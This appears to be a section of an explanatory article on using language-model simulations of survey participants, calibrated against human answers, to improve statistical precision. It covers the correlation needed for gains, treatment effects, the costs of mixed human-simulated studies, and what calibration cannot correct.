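The answers of Peng and colleagues' digital twins correlated at about 0.2 with those of the people they were modeled on, so adding 2,000 such twins would improve the food bank's estimate about as much as surveying eight more people. At $5 for a human answer and one cent for a simulated one, the food bank would spend $22 on simulated answers to save $40. Even with an unlimited number of twins, its sample of 200 people would give an estimate only as precise as one from 208 people. The food bank would also need 2,000 people who had already answered hundreds of questions to build the twins from, and it could ask some of them about the letter instead.

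The correlation would have to be at least 0.71 to halve the number of people a study needs. Even the perfect predictor in Ahn and colleagues' retest analysis, with its correlation of 0.78, would make a sample of 200 people only as informative as one of about 450.

#### Very small samples

The table assumes that the researcher knows the best weight. In practice, they have to estimate it from the human sample, and with few people the estimate can be poor enough to make the result less precise. Mani and colleagues worked out that, if the answers follow a bell curve and the simulated sample is very large, calibration improves precision only when the correlation is above 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of people in the human sample. At a correlation of 0.2, a study with fewer than 27 people would get a more precise estimate without the model.

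Using the same people to choose the weight and to calculate the estimate can also introduce a small bias and make the confidence interval too narrow. The usual remedy is to split the sample in two, use each half to choose the weight for the other, and average the results. At a correlation of 0.2, this raises the minimum to about 54 people.

### Treatment effects

In an experiment, the researcher calibrates the average for each condition separately and then takes the difference. The human answers in each condition correct the model's errors there, so exaggerated effects and user drift don't bias the result.

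Only the correlation within each condition matters. Suppose that people's willingness to give averages 40 points after the plain letter and 60 after the family letter, with a standard deviation of 20 in each group. A model predicts 40 for everyone who read the plain letter and 60 for everyone who read the family letter. Across the whole experiment, its predictions correlate with people's answers at 0.45, and it gets the effect exactly right. But it contributes nothing to the calibrated estimate, because it predicts the same answer for everyone within a condition, which makes its two averages equal and the correction zero.

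Calibration therefore makes no use of what models seem to do best, which is predicting an experiment's overall effect. In Hewitt and colleagues' working paper, GPT-4's predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with real ones across experiments, but that doesn't show whether it can predict which readers of one letter will give more. A researcher could average the model's predicted effect with the human result, but this would reintroduce the model's bias.

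Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*, argue that researchers don't need new methods for this. They can include the model's prediction for each participant as a control variable in an ordinary regression, which sets the prediction's weight automatically. The experiment doesn't need additional simulated participants, because the predictions help correct for chance differences between the people in the two conditions.

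They tested this on two of Peng and colleagues' experiments, each with 600 people, about whether a default option changes people's choices. GPT-5.4 received each participant's full record:

| | Organ donation | Green energy |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation within conditions | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Change in variance, weight chosen by regression | −2% | −14% |
| Change in variance, weight of 1 | +36% | +8% |
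| Change in variance, statistical model instead of GPT-5.4 | −4% | −14% |

The 14% reduction has about the same effect as surveying 695 people instead of 600. The predictions were probably better in that experiment because the records included questions about green attitudes. But a ridge regression did at least as well using ten scores that GPT-5.4 had helped choose from the same records.

Arbour and colleagues also used the twins without correction, combining each person's real answer in one condition with the twin's answer in the other. In people, the default raised the share choosing organ donation by 4 percentage points and the share choosing green energy by 25. With the twins' answers filled in, the estimates were −28 and −20 points.

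#### Slopes

Researchers can correct a slope in much the same way, using two regressions that Ludwig and colleagues describe in *Large Language Models*. Suppose the first regression shows that simulated gifts rise by $7 with each standard deviation of agreeableness. The second uses the human sample and shows that the model's error, the simulated gift minus the real one, rises by $3 with each standard deviation. Subtracting the second slope from the first gives a corrected slope of $4.

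Ludwig and colleagues tested the method by having several GPT models label the topics of 5,000 US Congressional bills from their descriptions, then using human labels for 250 of the bills to correct the estimates. Without correction, most of the estimated relationships between a bill's topic and facts such as its sponsor's party were substantially biased. The corrected estimates were close to unbiased, and on average more accurate than estimates from the 250 human labels alone. The gain will probably be smaller for simulated participants, because a person's opinion is much harder to predict than a bill's topic.

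Calibration also makes the choice among hundreds of defensible configurations matter less. After correction, they all estimate the same human quantity, and a bad configuration mostly makes the estimate less precise. A researcher who calibrates many configurations and reports only the one they prefer can still exploit chance, but much less than without calibration.

### What researchers have saved so far

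The measured gains are mostly small. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) proposes treating people as the gold standard and a model's predictions as extra observations that may or may not be informative. It also shows how to calculate the cheapest mix of the two for a given precision. Hullman and colleagues report that the study combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones, which raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, a gain of 13%. By the formula above, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35.

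Krsteski and colleagues calibrated simulated surveys with answers from only 100 people. Four small models, including GPT-4o mini, played people using personas based on those people's earlier answers. The questions were about what people had eaten in a day, whether they lived better than their parents had, and how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions.

| | Calories eaten | Living standards | Supreme Court |
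|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the average, simulation alone | 82% | 50% | 20% |
| Error in the average, after calibration | 4% | 4% | 8% |
| What 100 people were worth, estimated best weight | 114 people | 106 people | 101 people |
| What 100 people were worth, weight of 1 | 39 people | 80 people | 72 people |

Calibration removed most of the error, but nearly all of that improvement came from the 100 people, whose answers would have given an unbiased estimate without any model. Krsteski and colleagues also found that when a fixed number of human answers is divided between fine-tuning the model and correcting its errors, most should go to the correction.

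Researchers can also save money by varying how many people answer each question. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) describes a method that collects more human answers on the questions where the model's errors are hardest to correct. In two surveys, it reduced the number of human responses needed by about 10%.

The gains can be larger when the model has informative text to read. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2026) reanalysed an experiment on whether free access to scientific papers increases citations. GPT-4o-mini read the abstracts and judged which papers would be cited more. In one setting, using these judgments improved precision as much as adding nearly 50% more papers would have, although the model was judging papers rather than playing people.

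Their study also shows how to get more information from a model whose answers barely vary. When they asked GPT-4o-mini whether each of 1,003 people arrested on drug charges would be arrested again, it answered no for all of them, which made its predictions useless for calibration. They then showed the model pairs of defendants, asked which one was more likely to reoffend, and got a prediction that did vary by counting how often it picked each person.

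Ordinary data about people can be more useful than a model's predictions. Arbour and colleagues analyzed an experiment on an online platform that measured how many purchases or similar actions each user completed. Controlling for a model's predictions of how likely each user was to complete one reduced the variance by 1.3%. Controlling for the number each user had completed before the experiment reduced it by 15.5%, and controlling for both reduced it by 16.4%. For the food bank, last year's donations would probably be a better control variable than any persona.

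#### Planning a mixed study

van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, developed several calibrated estimates for experiments. Some use a different weight in each condition, in case the model predicts one group better than the other. Others have the model answer for every simulated participant under both conditions. A persona who gives generously after one letter tends to do so after the other, so the difference between its two answers varies less than either answer does. This reduces the noise that the simulated sample adds.

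*Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026), a guide to the software, shows how to plan a study with a budget of $5,000 when each person costs $5 and each prediction costs one cent. The software's recommended sample is 970 people and 7,500 simulated participants. Its expected standard error is 0.043, compared with 0.060 if all the money is spent on 1,000 people, so the mixed sample should be about as precise as a sample of 1,900 people.

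However, the data in this example are invented, and the predictions correlate with people's answers at about 0.64 in one condition and 0.77 in the other. At a correlation of 0.2, the 970 people and the simulated participants together would be worth at most about 1,010 people, only ten more than the budget would buy without a model. A small pilot study can show researchers whether their model's predictions correlate strongly or weakly with people's answers.

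### What calibration can't correct

Calibration can't help when there are no human answers, which is when a substitute for people would be most valuable. Researchers have proposed simulating people from the past, groups that are hard to recruit, and experiments too harmful to run. Someone could measure a model's errors about today's voters and use them to correct its simulation of voters from 1950. But this assumes the model makes the same errors about both groups, which nobody can check. Validating a simulation in one experiment and trusting it in another has the same weakness.

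Ludwig and colleagues consider whether a researcher could estimate the error by treating different prompts or models as independent measurements and using their disagreements. They reject this because models learn from overlapping text and tend to make the same mistakes.

The same limit applies within a study. Correcting the average gift doesn't correct the average for Republicans, or the answers to the next question, because the model's errors may differ for those. Each subgroup needs its own human answers. If only 20 of the 200 nurses are Republicans, a model that correlates at 0.2 would probably make the estimate for Republicans worse. Calibration also doesn't make any individual twin more accurate.

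Hullman and colleagues object that once a researcher has enough human data to estimate the model's errors reliably, the researcher may already be able to answer the question from those data alone. The extra work of simulating participants and correcting the results makes most sense when human answers are expensive and a small gain in precision matters, as in some health research.

Calibration also can only bring the simulation closer to the human participants' answers. If they said how much they would give but didn't actually give any money, the calibrated result is still about hypothetical gifts.

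For a trait such as agreeableness, the correction works only if researchers have measured the trait in people. They can give 200 nurses a personality questionnaire, ask about their gifts, and use a model to estimate more precisely how gifts vary with the questionnaire score. But if a researcher adds "You are extremely agreeable" to Dana's persona, no human participant corresponds to the new Dana, so the researcher has no human answer to compare with hers. The human data can't show whether that sentence makes her one or five standard deviations more agreeable than average, or whether it also changes her politics.
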